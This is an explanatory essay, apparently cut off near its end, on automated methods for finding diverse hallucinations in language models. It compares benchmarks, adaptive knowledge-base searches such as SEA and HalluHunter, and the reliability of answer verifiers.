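# Finding many different hallucinations in a language model automatically, and measuring how different they are

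## What a hallucination is, and why a thousand errors may be only one finding

A large language model is a program that learns from a large body of text how writing tends to continue, then uses what it learned to produce new text. People use these models to answer factual questions, and the best models now answer most of them correctly. Some answers are false, and these usually sound as fluent and confident as the true ones. Researchers call these false statements hallucinations.

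Developers would like to find hallucinations before users do. The established method is a benchmark, a fixed list of questions with known answers. The alternative is a program that writes its own questions, puts them to the model and checks the answers, repeating this until its budget runs out. Such a program can find thousands of errors, but they may all be versions of one mistake. Researchers have therefore built searches that look for many different mistakes, along with measures of how different the results are.

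### Which false statements count

The word "hallucination" has no settled meaning. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) uses it for content that is factually incorrect, contradictory or fabricated without a reliable basis, which covers almost any error. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a set of hallucination tests, sorts hallucinations by what the output conflicts with. An intrinsic hallucination conflicts with a supplied text, as when a model summarizes a company's annual report and gives a sales figure that appears nowhere in it. This kind is fairly easy to check, because the output can be compared with the text. An extrinsic hallucination is inconsistent with the training data, which is all the model has to draw on when no text is supplied.

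They treat contradicting real-world facts as a separate problem, which they call a failure of factuality. On their account, a model that faithfully repeats a falsehood from its training data has not hallucinated. They make this distinction partly because the two problems need different remedies. Teaching a model to decline when it is uncertain reduces hallucination but adds no factual knowledge.

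The separation is hard to apply from outside, though, because someone testing a commercial model generally cannot search its training data. Even Bang and colleagues have to assume that the data includes Wikipedia. An outsider can at least try to check whether a statement is true. From here on, a hallucination is a false factual statement that a model presents as true, wherever the falsehood came from. The drawback of this definition is that it groups misremembered facts with well-remembered myths. The setting is "closed-book", meaning that the model answers from memory, with no document or web search.

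The words "presents as true" also matter, because a model that replies that it does not know has not hallucinated, however easy the question was. A confident tone does not reliably show that the model is sure of its answer. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and testing report that accompanies a release), Anthropic describes a surprising number of cases in which the model confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

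### One question through the loop

One of the sample questions in HalluLens asks who relieved General Douglas MacArthur in April 1951. The program or model that writes such questions is called the question generator. Bang and colleagues use a language model, which receives a random section of a Wikipedia page and writes a question answerable from that section. In a separate step, a model writes the reference answer from the same section. If the section does not answer the question, the generator writes another.

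Suppose the reference answer is President Harry Truman. The target model, which is the model being tested, gets the question without the Wikipedia section and answers "Dwight Eisenhower". The verifier, the procedure that decides whether an answer is wrong, compares this with the reference answer and rejects it. (A verifier may match the words, use another model as a judge, or look up a source.) This counts as one error, or failure case, which is a question whose answer from the target model the verifier marked wrong.

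The example is ambiguous because relieving an officer can also mean taking over from him, and General Matthew Ridgway took over from MacArthur. A target model that answers "Ridgway" is arguably right, but a verifier given only Truman's name would still record an error.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *PROBELLM*, a system that searches for model failures automatically, give the loop a formal statement. For a question x, the target model gives an answer f(x), and y*(x) is the reference answer. The verifier V returns 1 if it confirms the answer as correct and 0 otherwise, so an error is any x for which

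V(f(x), y*(x)) = 0.

Read literally, this also makes a refusal an error, because a refusal is not a correct answer. A search for hallucinations therefore needs to set refusals aside first, as HalluLens does before judging the remaining replies.

A search is adaptive if it records each question and its outcome and uses that record to choose the next question. HalluLens is not adaptive, because it draws its pages at random, regardless of the target model's answers. Every search, adaptive or not, has a query budget, which limits either the number of questions it may ask the target model or their total cost.

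### How often current models hallucinate

The company Artificial Analysis runs a closed-book test called AA-Omniscience, with questions from law, health, software engineering and other fields. On September 1, 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 got 67.2% of the questions right, the highest share the company had measured. The model's hallucination rate was 72.6%.

Those two numbers are compatible because Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that were not correct, which include partial answers and refusals. For Fable 5.1, 32.8% of responses were not correct, and 72.6% of those were wrong answers, so about 24% of all its responses were wrong. Bang and colleagues define the hallucination rate as the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not refuse. Fable 5.1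 attempted 93.4% of the questions, so its rate by their formula is about 25% instead of 72.6%.

Much of the difference between models comes from how readily they decline to answer. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis measured a hallucination rate of 86% for GPT-5.5, which then had the highest accuracy, 57%. On version 1.1 of the test, launched in October, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. The question set had changed, so the two rates are only loosely comparable, but that change is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

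Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports a net score of 0.57 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The score is correct answers minus incorrect ones, with refusals counted as zero. Anthropic adds that the model declines less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and so gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A net score doesn't show this trade-off, because a model with 57% right and no errors would get the same 0.57 as one with 78% right and 21% wrong.

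None of these figures identifies the facts that a model gets wrong. For that a developer needs the errors themselves.

### Two results of the same size

Two searches could each give a developer 1,000 genuine errors. The first search's errors could all be wrong dates for minor battles, such as a skirmish of the Thirty Years' War placed four years late or a river crossing in the Paraguayan War put in the wrong month. The second search's errors could cover drug interactions, tax thresholds, cricket records, building codes, the plots of forgotten novels and a few hundred other subjects.

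The first set is close to a single failure mode, which is a group of errors that share one pattern or cause. The developer can address it fairly quickly, for instance by adding military chronologies to the training data, or by training the model to decline or look up the date when someone asks about an obscure battle. A thousand examples are more than enough to test whether the repair worked. The developer can also use them to check finer points, such as whether the errors are worse for battles before 1700 or outside Europe. But 50 examples would have done nearly as well for most of this, and after the repair the developer knows no more about how well the model answers questions about drug interactions than before the search.

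With the second set, the developer can decide where to look next, which subjects need better data, and perhaps which uses of the model to warn customers about. But 1,000 errors spread over 400 subjects come to only two or three per subject. Two wrong answers about building codes may be isolated mistakes or part of a larger problem, so the developer would have to ask the model more questions about building codes before trying to fix anything.

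A good search therefore needs some of both, and Huang and colleagues, who put the weight on failure modes over single cases, offer a simple formula for the balance. If a search has found K failure modes, and mode k contains n_k errors, the value of the whole set is

U = min(n_1, m) + min(n_2, m) + … + min(n_K, m),

where m is a cap on the credit that any one mode can earn. Take m = 10. The thousand wrong battle dates, if they are one mode, are worth 10. A thousand errors in 40 modes of 25 are worth 400, and in 200 modes of five they are worth the full 1,000. Huang and colleagues say that this quantity is difficult to optimise directly and use it to guide the design of their search.

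The formula doesn't specify how to find K. Reading and sorting thousands of errors by hand would be tedious, so most methods start from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. Each question becomes a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions or more. The battle questions would form one tight cluster, while the second set would be spread out.

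Errors spread across many subjects may still share one cause, though the spread is some evidence that they don't. Suppose every error in the second set were a wrong number, whether the threshold, the dose, the batting average or the minimum width of a staircase. The subjects would still vary widely, but the errors might all come from one weakness, poor recall of exact figures. The wrong battle dates, in contrast, could have two causes if the model confused two battles with the same name in some cases and invented the date in others.

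### What a fixed list of questions misses

A benchmark protects against a lopsided set of errors because its makers can choose the subjects in advance. Its first weakness is its size. AA-Omniscience v1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. HalluLens draws on a pool of 44,754 Wikipedia pages. With one question per page, 3,000 questions would reach only about one page in fifteen, and each page holds many facts. A model may have a serious gap in a subject that none of the questions cover.

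Bang and colleagues also point out that once a list of questions is online, later models may be trained on it and then answer those questions correctly without being able to answer others on the same subject. How much this happens varies. Artificial Analysis compared the public and private questions of AA-Omniscience v1.1 across 86 models and found that net scores differed by only 0.2 points on average, on a scale from −100 to 100. If anything, the public questions were slightly harder, so leakage does not seem to have inflated the public scores for that test at that date.

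It is harder to keep a list of questions from going stale. Some answers change, such as those to questions about the latest Summer Olympics. More often, models improve until some questions are too easy to separate them. Version 1.1 of AA-Omniscience dropped such questions, which lowered most scores even though the models had not changed. Huang and colleagues stress a deeper problem, that each new model makes different errors from the last, while the list still reflects what its writers thought worth asking at the time.

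HalluLens deals with leakage and some of the staleness by writing new questions for every test. It sorts Wikipedia pages into ten levels of difficulty and takes 500 pages from each, using a page's centrality in the network of links as a proxy for how often its content appears in training data. Results for the same model vary by about one percentage point or less between runs, so the method works well for measuring a rate. It is a wasteful way to find errors, though, because the 5,000 questions come from randomly drawn pages, and 4,750 of them would find no error in a model that gets 95% right.

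### Why a search for errors repeats itself

An adaptive search is meant to cut that waste by returning to topics where the target model has already failed. What it finds depends on how it measures success. Suppose it counts only errors and can ask 10,000 questions. Early results suggest that the target model gets 80% of minor battle dates wrong and 10% of everything else. Asking only about battle dates should produce about 8,000 errors, compared with 4,500 if the search divides its questions evenly between battle dates and everything else, and 1,000 if it avoids battle dates. The search therefore scores highest by asking only about battle dates from then on.

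This is mode collapse, in which a question generator narrows to one kind of question that reliably produces errors. The generator is working as designed when this happens. It doesn't even need to find new battles to ask about, because rewording an old question earns as much credit as finding an error about medicine. Asking 100,000 questions would produce about 80,000 errors but still only one finding.

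A search that favors whatever has worked before will also favor questions that the verifier grades wrongly. If the target model keeps correctly answering "Ridgway" and the verifier keeps rejecting it, rewordings of the MacArthur question count as much as real errors, and the search will produce more of them. Even a search without this bias will report some false errors if reference answers are wrong. When Bang and colleagues inspected a sample of their automatically written reference answers, 2.8% were incorrect. If a target model is truly wrong on 3% of questions, a verifier using reference answers with that error rate could report nearly as many false errors as real ones.

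## Checking that an answer is really wrong

A verifier compares the target model's answer with a reference answer that is supposed to be right, and either the reference or the comparison can be at fault. In the MacArthur example, the reference answer was too narrow. In other cases the reference is fine but the comparison fails, as when a program rejects "UK" because the reference is "United Kingdom".

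### Where the right answer comes from

The simplest method is to write the question and its answer from the same source, as HalluLens does. *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (Song, Ding and colleagues, 2025) also uses Wikipedia. In its system, SEA (stochastic error ascent), GPT-4o writes multiple-choice questions from each paragraph and rewords each question several times, because the phrasing alone may cause a model to answer incorrectly. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* (2024) describes HalluHunter, which uses Wikidata, a public database of facts stored as triplets such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.). It applies grammatical rules to turn each triplet into a yes-or-no question, a question with four options, or an open question beginning with a word like "who" or "where".

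When the target model has to pick an option, the program only needs to check a letter or a word. But guessing then hides errors, because a model that answers at random will still get about half of the yes-or-no questions and a quarter of the four-option questions right. Open questions are much harder to guess correctly, but they need a more flexible comparison. In every format, wrong, outdated or missing information in the source can make the verifier's verdict wrong.

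A judging model is a language model that reads the question and the answer and decides whether the answer is right. If it also has a reference answer, it mostly has to recognize paraphrases. ProbeLLM, by Huang and colleagues, uses GPT-5.2 in this way and restricts the search to questions with definite answers, so that the judge has a clear reference to compare with. A judge without a reference has to rely on what it learned in training, and it will pass a false answer if it learned the same falsehood. This is more likely when the judge and the target model come from the same family. Song and colleagues found that such models, for example GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, tend to give similar answers.

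The third option is a model that can look things up or calculate. ProbeLLM's question generator can search the web and run Python programs, both to write a question and to establish the answer. If a program crashes, the generator can try up to three more times before ProbeLLM discards the question. Web search can find facts newer than the model's training data or missing from the database. But a program can compute the wrong formula without crashing, and a search can turn up a popular mistake. For example, veins look blue because of the way skin and tissue absorb and scatter light, but many people believe it is because the blood in them has lost its oxygen. That blood is dark red. A verifier that relies on the first few search results could easily accept the myth.

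Searching the web also costs more. Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, collected false statements that models made while reasoning about questions. For questions about stories, GPT-4.1-mini could check the statements against the story for about $10 per set. For general trivia, it had to search the web, which cost about $35 per set even though each set held fewer than half as many statements. Checking every statement would have cost more, so the model first picked three suspicious ones from each piece of reasoning and searched only for those.

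### How well the verifiers did

Song and colleagues asked five students to check 1,000 randomly chosen SEA questions against their source paragraphs. All 1,000 passed, so the true failure rate on this check is probably below 0.3%. But the students checked only that the answer was in the paragraph and correct according to it, not that the paragraph itself was true. They could also see the paragraph, which the target model can't, so a question about what "the club" won in "its second season" could pass this check and still be impossible to answer from memory.

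The HalluHunter paper compares five ways of matching open answers to the reference. Three annotators labeled 500 answers by hand, 238 as wrong and 262 as right. Levenshtein distance counts the single-character edits that turn one text into another, and 1-gram similarity measures how many words the two share. The next two methods compare embeddings, one of the words and the other of the whole answer. The last uses a June 2023 version of ChatGPT to check whether the two answers are equivalent. In the table, precision is the share of rejected answers that were really wrong, and recall is the share of wrong answers that the method rejected. The last two columns are counts calculated from these percentages.

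| Method | Precision | Recall | Wrong answers caught (of 238) | Right answers rejected (of 262) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levenshtein distance | 72.6% | 99.2% | 236 | 89 |
| 1-gram similarity | 61.7% | 100% | 238 | 148 |
| Word embedding | 72.8% | 91.2% | 217 | 81 |
| Sentence transformer | 78.2% | 97.9% | 233 | 65 |
| ChatGPT | 100% | 65.5% | 156 | 0 |

HalluHunter uses the sentence transformer, which embeds the whole answer, and rejects any answer whose similarity to the reference is below 0.6. This method catches nearly every error, which is the reason *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* gives for choosing it, but it also rejects a quarter of the right answers, a serious drawback if the aim is to collect real errors. In HalluHunter's first round, which picks its questions at random, GPT-4o scored 50.8% on open questions in the humanities. If the rates in the table apply there, its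 real accuracy was about 67%, and a third of its reported errors were right answers. The yes-or-no and four-option questions avoid this problem because HalluHunter checks them by exact match. The appendix includes instructions for annotators to recheck 100 reported failures against internet sources, but the paper doesn't report the results.

Huang and colleagues had five computer science students audit ProbeLLM. The students judged 93.6% of the questions answerable, 96.4% unambiguous, and 93.6% of the reference answers correct. In a separate step, they checked GPT-5.2's verdicts on the target models' answers and agreed with every one, although Huang and colleagues do not report how many they checked. That is much better than ChatGPT's recall in the HalluHunter test, as expected from a much newer model.

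Wrong reference answers are a bigger concern than the judge. DeepSeek-V3.2 was marked wrong on 36% of its questions when ProbeLLM started from MMLU, a broad academic test. If 6.4% of the reference answers there were wrong, in line with the audit, and DeepSeek answered all of those questions correctly, nearly a fifth of its reported errors would actually be correct answers.

### Why a good model needs a better verifier

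Suppose a search puts 10,000 questions to a target model, which gets 200 of them wrong. The verifier catches all 200 but also wrongly rejects 98 of the 9,800 right answers, or 1%. The search then reports 298 errors, about a third of which are actually right answers.

More generally, let e be the share of questions the target model gets wrong, r the share of those errors that the verifier catches, and f the share of right answers that it wrongly rejects. The share of reported errors that are false is

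f(1 − e) / (f(1 − e) + re).

The share of reported errors that are false rises as the target model improves. If the model in the example got 2,000 questions wrong instead of 200, the same verifier would report 80 false errors alongside the 2,000 real ones, so only about 4% of the reported errors would be false.

A precision figure therefore applies only to models that are wrong about as often as those in the test. Nearly half of the answers in HalluHunter's sample were wrong. If the sentence transformer caught wrong answers and rejected right ones at the same rates as in that sample, it would flag 196 wrong answers and about 2,430 right ones for the model that gets 200 of 10,000 questions wrong. ChatGPT had perfect precision because it rejected none of the 262 right answers, but its true rate of wrong rejections could still be about 1%, the rate in the example.

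To bring the share of reported errors that are false down to 5% in the example, the verifier could wrongly reject only about one right answer in 930. Confirming such a low rate on randomly chosen questions would mean labelling thousands of answers. Rechecking the 298 reported errors by hand takes much less work and also removes the false ones. Atmakuru and Goyal did something close to this. One of them looked up 200 trivia statements that the verifier had labelled false and found that 98% were false. However, their target models were fairly weak, and 27% to 46% of the sentences these models wrote while reasoning about trivia contained falsehoods. The same verifier would probably have lower precision on a stronger model.

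False errors can also make a result look more diverse than it is. Suppose the 10,000 questions cover 200 topics, with 50 questions each, and the 200 real errors all fall in ten topics, 20 in each. False errors caused by ambiguous wording or poor matching can occur in any topic. If each right answer has a 1% chance of being rejected, about 75 of the other 190 topics will show at least one error. The developer will then see errors in about 85 topics, although the real errors are in only ten.

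Mistakes by the verifier can nearly double a measure of diversity, even under the formula from Huang and colleagues, which caps the credit for each failure mode. If each topic counts as a failure mode and the cap is ten errors, the real errors are worth 100. The false errors add about 95, because they are spread across too many topics to reach the cap.

Some false errors follow a pattern. If a verifier rejects every distance given in miles because the references are in kilometres, the search will report what looks like a genuine failure mode.

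### Questions with more than one right answer

To avoid ambiguous open questions, HalluHunter uses a triplet only if the database lists a single answer. It can generate a question about the capital of China, but not about "the city of China", because Wikidata lists many cities. This rule can fail when the database is incomplete. If a politician has two children and Wikidata lists only one, the rule allows the question "Who is the politician's child?", and the verifier rejects the other child's name.

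A multiple-choice question can also have more than one right answer. One of HalluHunter's sample questions asks where Michelle Obama's spouse was educated and offers Harvard, UCLA, Stanford and MIT. HalluHunter takes the wrong options from other triplets with the same relation, in this case places where other people studied. If one of those had been Columbia, where Barack Obama also studied, the question would have had two right answers. Correct numbers can be rejected too. Wikidata might give the atomic mass of hydrogen as 1.008, and a verifier that compares the text strictly would reject 1.00794, which is the same value to more decimal places.

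Outdated database entries can cause mistakes in either direction. If the database still lists a mayor who lost the last election, the verifier will reject a target model's answer that names the new mayor and accept one that names the old mayor. An answer that was true when the developer collected the training data but is false now still counts as a hallucination under the definition used here. But it is useful to record such errors separately, because the remedy is newer data or a web search.

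HalluHunter also tells the target model to reply with only a word or phrase, and counts a refusal as wrong. It does this to measure how many facts a model can recall, though *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* acknowledges that declining to answer is often better than guessing in real use. Some of the errors HalluHunter collects are therefore guesses the model might not have made if it had been allowed to say it didn't know.

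### False statements that the model does not present as true

Li, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents*, train a model to write prompts that produce a chosen behavior in a target model. When the behavior is a hallucination, they specify it as a question and an answer, such as "Why do veins appear blue?" and "due to deoxygenated blood". A judging model then estimates how well the target model's response fits that answer.

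A response can contain a false claim that the target model isn't asserting. For example, a prompt might ask for a story in which an old vampire teaches a young one to find a vein, and the old vampire might explain that veins are blue because the blood in them has no oxygen left. The target model has given this myth to a character, but a verifier that checks only whether the sentence is false will count it as a hallucination. This can also happen without fiction. Li and colleagues point out that a prompt can get the desired output by asking the target model to repeat it.

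The judge therefore needs to see both the prompt and the response, and to decide separately whether the model presented the statement as true. Li and colleagues report a hallucination rate of 85%, but that figure is less informative if some of the responses are stories or repetitions.

### Giving the model the benefit of the doubt

A verifier can avoid some false errors by counting a statement as wrong only when there is evidence that it is false. Atmakuru and Goyal do this for trivia, keeping a suspicious statement only if a web search confirms that it is false. More broadly, a verifier can count a claim as true whenever it is too vague to check or the search finds no evidence either way. "The bridge was important to the region" would then not count as an error, and neither would a claim about a village that is barely mentioned online.

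However, this rule misses many fabrications. Song and colleagues mention models that attribute a fictitious paper to a real researcher. There is unlikely to be a web page stating that the paper does not exist, so a verifier that needs such evidence will accept the citation. The rule probably misses the most in obscure subjects, where few sources contradict an invented detail, so the errors it finds may look less varied than the full set of the model's mistakes. A developer can catch some of these cases by checking records that should be complete. For example, if a journal's own index has no article with the cited title, that is good evidence that the model made the article up.

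## Following past errors through a knowledge base

An obvious place for an adaptive search to look next is near the last mistake, because a model that gets one Baroque composer's operas wrong may get another's wrong too. A knowledge base, which is a large organised store of texts or facts such as Wikipedia or Wikidata, makes similar composers easy to find. To follow up earlier errors, SEA retrieves paragraphs that resemble the ones behind those errors, while HalluHunter retrieves database entries about similar things or the same kind of fact.

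### How SEA chooses its next paragraphs

Song and colleagues built SEA's knowledge base from 7.1 million English Wikipedia pages, which they divided into 28.8 million paragraphs. They want the set of paragraphs S on which the target model fails most often. If g(S) is the set of questions written from S, each with a reference answer y, the objective is to maximise

T(S) = (number of questions in g(S) for which f(x) ≠ y) / (number of questions in g(S)),

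while the cost of the search stays below a budget C. Nothing in this objective rewards variety, so any variety has to come from the way SEA searches.

SEA begins with 40 paragraphs spread evenly over Wikipedia's 13 top-level categories, such as "History and events" and "Health and fitness". GPT-4o writes 25 multiple-choice questions for each paragraph, and the target model answers all 1,000. If the model gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the paragraph becomes a "source error", and the search continues from there.

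For each source error, SEA looks for the 50 paragraphs with the most similar embeddings. Comparing the error with all 28.8 million paragraphs would be slow, so SEA first compares it with a summary of every page, then with only the paragraphs on the closest pages. It pools the results from all the source errors, picks 40 paragraphs at random from the pool, and repeats the process. Suppose ten of the first 40 paragraphs become source errors and six of those are about history. The pool then holds up to 500 paragraphs, about 300 of them similar to the history errors, so about 24 of the next 40 will probably be about history or a related subject.

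Twenty such steps use 800 paragraphs and 20,000 questions. Since 800 times 25 is exactly 20,000, the 25 questions per paragraph must include the rewordings that SEA uses to rule out errors caused only by a question's wording. Song and colleagues' diagram appears to show five questions, each worded five ways. If so, the 20,000 questions cover only about 4,000 facts.

SEA also gives up on source errors that lead nowhere. It links each source error to the similar ones found in the next step, which forms a kind of family tree. If D(p) is the set of all descendants of paragraph p, its cumulative error is

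π(p) = (1 / |D(p)|) × Σ T({v}), summed over every v in D(p).

The cumulative error of a source error p is the average error rate of the paragraphs that p led to. SEA drops p if this average is below 0.5. For example, if p led to three paragraphs with error rates of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, its cumulative error is 0.4, so SEA would stop searching near p.

This example doesn't quite fit the published definitions. Under them, the tree contains only source errors, each with an error rate above 0.5, so the average could never fall below 0.5. But pruning changed the results when Song and colleagues tested it, so their program presumably also counts retrieved paragraphs on which the target model did well.

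### What SEA found

Song and colleagues ran SEA on eight models, including GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. They counted between 203 and 355 source errors per model, or 25% to 44% of the 800 paragraphs. To test whether retrieval was responsible for these results, they reran the search on four of the models with parts of the method removed. The overall error rate barely rose when SEA chose every batch at random. It rose more with retrieval but no pruning, though after a few steps it began to fall behind the full method's rate.

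Paragraphs similar to past errors produce more errors than random paragraphs, but similarity is only a rough guide. Song and colleagues also trained a small model on the errors already found, hoping to extend the search with fewer resources, but its predictions were less than 70% accurate on new cases.

They compared SEA with AutoBencher, a system that builds difficult benchmarks by proposing topics and retrieving pages about them. With 2,000 questions each, the models' average error rate was 0.38 on SEA's questions and 0.30 on AutoBencher's. The gap was largest for DeepSeek-V3, at 0.42 against 0.26, and was only 0.03 for both DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o-mini. SEA had an advantage because it searched separately for each model's weaknesses, while all eight models answered the same AutoBencher questions.

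For every model, SEA's cumulative error rate climbed steeply and then levelled off. Song and colleagues interpret this as SEA finding high-impact errors early and subtler or rarer ones later. But the curve is an average over all the questions so far, so it levels off whenever the model gets new questions wrong about as often as earlier ones. If it is flat at 0.4, each step of 1,000 questions still produces about 400 wrong answers, which could be new mistakes or the same mistake in new places.

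Writing the questions cost about $30 per model. Getting answers cost from $0.35 for GPT-4o-mini to $48 for DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length even about multiple-choice questions. DeepSeek-R1 produced about 980 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with six for GPT-4o-mini.

### Forty times as many errors?

Song and colleagues also report that SEA finds 40.7 times as many errors as Automated Capability Discovery (ACD), in which one language model invents tasks for another. For GPT-4o, they count 247 errors from SEA and three from ACD on the same budget. However, an error for SEA is a paragraph on which most answers were wrong (a source error), whereas an error for ACD is a failed task.

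A source error in SEA and a failure in ACD are very different units. In *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration* (Lu, Hu and Clune, 2025), the inventing model writes "task families", each a small program with several test items for one capability. ACD compares each proposal with the most similar earlier tasks and discards it if they overlap too much. In the paper's run on GPT-4o, only 1,330 of 5,000 proposals survived. Three ACD failures are therefore likely to be three different weaknesses. SEA instead searches for paragraphs that resemble earlier ones, so its 247 source errors could easily come from a few dozen weaknesses.

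ACD's failures aren't always factual errors either. Lu and colleagues describe one in which GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise them and replace "dog" with "cat", but did not replace "dog".

The figure of 40.7 is also fragile. It is the average of seven models' ratios of source errors to failed tasks, which range from 16 for DeepSeek-R1 to 82 for GPT-4o. (ACD could not run on o1-mini because of OpenAI's usage policy.) One more failed task would lower GPT-4o's ratio to 62. Across all seven models, there were 1,779 source errors and 56 failed tasks, a ratio of 32.

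Song and colleagues also put SEA's cost per error at $0.006, 599 times lower than ACD's $3.60. The units differ even more in this comparison, because SEA's figure appears to count every wrong answer, including rewordings of the same question, while ACD's is per failed task. SEA costs about $43 per model on average, and dividing that by roughly 7,600 wrong answers gives the $0.006. Per source error, SEA costs about $0.16, 22 times less than ACD.

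SEA is probably still the cheaper way to find factual errors, because ACD has no outside source of facts and wasn't designed to find them. But neither ratio is evidence that SEA finds more kinds of error.

### How HalluHunter chooses its next triplet

HalluHunter works with single facts from Wikidata instead of paragraphs. It covers the humanities, social science, and STEM (science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Each domain has more than 500,000 triplets about over 10,000 entities, such as people, places or chemical elements.

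After the grammatical rules turn a triplet into a question, ChatGPT polishes the wording. *Identifying the Achilles' Heel* also tests having ChatGPT write the whole question. Annotators found that 26 of 200 questions written that way were not what the researchers had asked for, whereas 98.5% of the rule-based questions kept the intended meaning.

The seed round uses random triplets. Each later round, called a trial, makes a new question of the same format for each question in the round before. The program first updates its record of how often the target model has been right about each relation, such as "capital" or "atomic mass". Then, for each old question, it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and follows one of three rules:

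- If the number is below 0.2, it picks a triplet whose relation the model has got right less than 40% of the time.
- If the number is 0.2 or more and the old answer was wrong, it finds the ten entities most similar to the subject of the old question and picks a triplet about one of them.
- If the number is 0.2 or more and the old answer was right, it picks any unused triplet at random.

HalluHunter finds similar entities using embeddings trained on the network of triplets, so two entities count as similar if they have similar links to other entities, regardless of the wording of any text about them.

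Suppose the target model fails a seed question about the triplet (hydrogen, atomic mass, 1.008). Its record on "atomic mass" gets worse. In Trial 1, the program draws 0.63, so it looks up the entities closest to hydrogen, which probably include other elements, and picks a triplet about oxygen. It could use any unused fact about oxygen, but suppose it picks the atomic mass again and the model answers correctly. In Trial 2, a draw of 0.41 would lead to a random triplet, perhaps about Dijkstra's algorithm, and the program would stop moving from one element to another. A draw of 0.12 would instead lead to a weak relation. If the model has been doing badly on prime factors, the next question might ask for a prime factor of 91.

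The paper calls the 0.2 an "explore constant". The name is confusing because the number sets how often the search returns to relations already known to be weak, while most of the exploring comes from the random choice after a right answer.

### How far accuracy fell

*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* tested nine models, with 1,000 questions per format and domain in each round. The paper appeared at a conference in July 2026, but the newest model it tested dates from May 2025. The table gives the median accuracy across models and question formats.

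| Round | Humanities | Social science | STEM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seed | 71.2% | 69.9% | 64.9% |
| Trial 1 | 54.2% | 52.4% | 47.8% |
| Trial 2 | 51.6% | 46.2% | 42.8% |
| Trial 3 | 49.2% | 43.9% | 40.6% |
| Trial 4 | 49.5% | 40.5% | 41.5% |
| Trial 5 | 46.2% | 38.4% | 37.3% |

More than half of the drop in each domain came in the first trial. Running out of easy facts can't explain this early drop, because 1,000 questions use only a tiny fraction of 500,000 triplets.

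By Trial 5, some models did about as well as random guessing. On STEM questions, Claude Sonnet 4 correctly answered 53.1% of the yes-or-no questions and 24.7% of the four-option questions, where guessing would get 50% and 25%. At that level, a search can't make the questions any harder for the model, but it can still find more questions that are equally hard.

Accuracy fell most on open questions, with GPT-4o dropping from 50.8% to 9.1% in the humanities. HalluHunter's verifier also rejects about a quarter of right answers to these questions. If it did so at the same rate in Trial 5, GPT-4o's true accuracy would still be only about 10%, so the fall would be real. But the rate could be much higher by then, because the search returns to relations where the model scored poorly, including any that the verifier misgrades, such as one with dates for answers.

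### Questions that chain several facts

HalluHunter can also join triplets into multi-hop questions, which require two or more facts in sequence. Answering "Where did Michelle Obama's spouse study?", for example, requires one fact to identify her spouse and another to identify where he studied. GPT-4o's accuracy on four-option STEM questions fell from 72.6% with one fact to 49.6% with two, 34.6% with three and 33.4% with four.

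*Identifying the Achilles' Heel* presents such results as evidence of limits in reasoning as well as in factual recall. For GPT-4o, the growing chance of missing at least one fact explains most of the fall in accuracy. If the model knows or lacks each fact independently, and guesses among the four options when it lacks any fact in the chain, its one-fact scores predict average accuracies across the three domains of 63%, 52% and 45% for two, three and four facts. The actual averages were 62%, 48% and 46%. Most of these errors could therefore be ordinary gaps in single facts, which are harder to diagnose in a chain because the missing fact can't be identified from the wrong answer.

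Adaptive trials also lowered accuracy on two-fact questions, from 74.8% to 35.6% for GPT-4o on four-option humanities questions. Some results are too low for ignorance to explain. Qwen-3 dropped to 24.2% on yes-or-no STEM questions in Trial 4, where random guessing would have scored about 50%. Such a score could come from refusals, which HalluHunter counts as wrong, or from faulty questions or reference answers. A developer would need to read the questions before calling those errors hallucinations.

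### Random sampling for comparison

*KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) also takes its facts from Wikidata, but its questions don't depend on the target model's earlier answers. The program draws a random batch of entities and sorts them by type, with rarer types first (paintings before businesses, businesses before people), which adds some variety. It then takes the first entity with enough usable facts and asks the model for an overview of about 200 words that includes three randomly chosen details, such as a person's occupation, place of birth and children.

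Each of 25 models answered ten sets of 150 questions. The first check tested whether the reply described the right entity, and the second tested whether it contained the three details. GPT-5, which had the best overall score, failed the first check on 8% of the questions it attempted and got 24% of the details wrong in the rest. That 24% includes details the model left out, which are not hallucinations. The second check disagreed with human judges on about one detail in eight.

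Random sets of questions can differ in difficulty, so Robertson and colleagues adjusted each score for how hard the requested details usually are and how well known the entities are, based on page views, links and similar statistics. This only reduced the typical spread between a model's ten scores from 2.57 to 2.45 percentage points, so 150 random questions already gave a fairly stable estimate.

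An adaptive search can't provide such an estimate. GPT-4o's 9.1% in Trial 5 applies only to the questions HalluHunter had selected by then, and only the seed round can be used to estimate how often the model is wrong across the whole database. Random sampling, however, rarely follows up the errors it finds. Wikidata has about 118 million entities, so 1,500 questions will seldom test the same small gap in a model's knowledge twice. If a model gets the painter of one minor Flemish altarpiece wrong, nothing in KGHaluBench will lead to a question about the altarpiece in the next village, although the answer could help a developer see whether the error was isolated.

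All three methods also have the same gaps in coverage as their sources. Robertson and colleagues warn that Wikidata has limited coverage of non-English entities and marginalised topics. The English Wikipedia, which SEA uses, probably has similar gaps.

### What keeps the searches from narrowing

Searching near past errors works because errors cluster, but clustering also makes each new error likely to resemble the last one. Both methods include steps that counter this tendency, though SEA has fewer.

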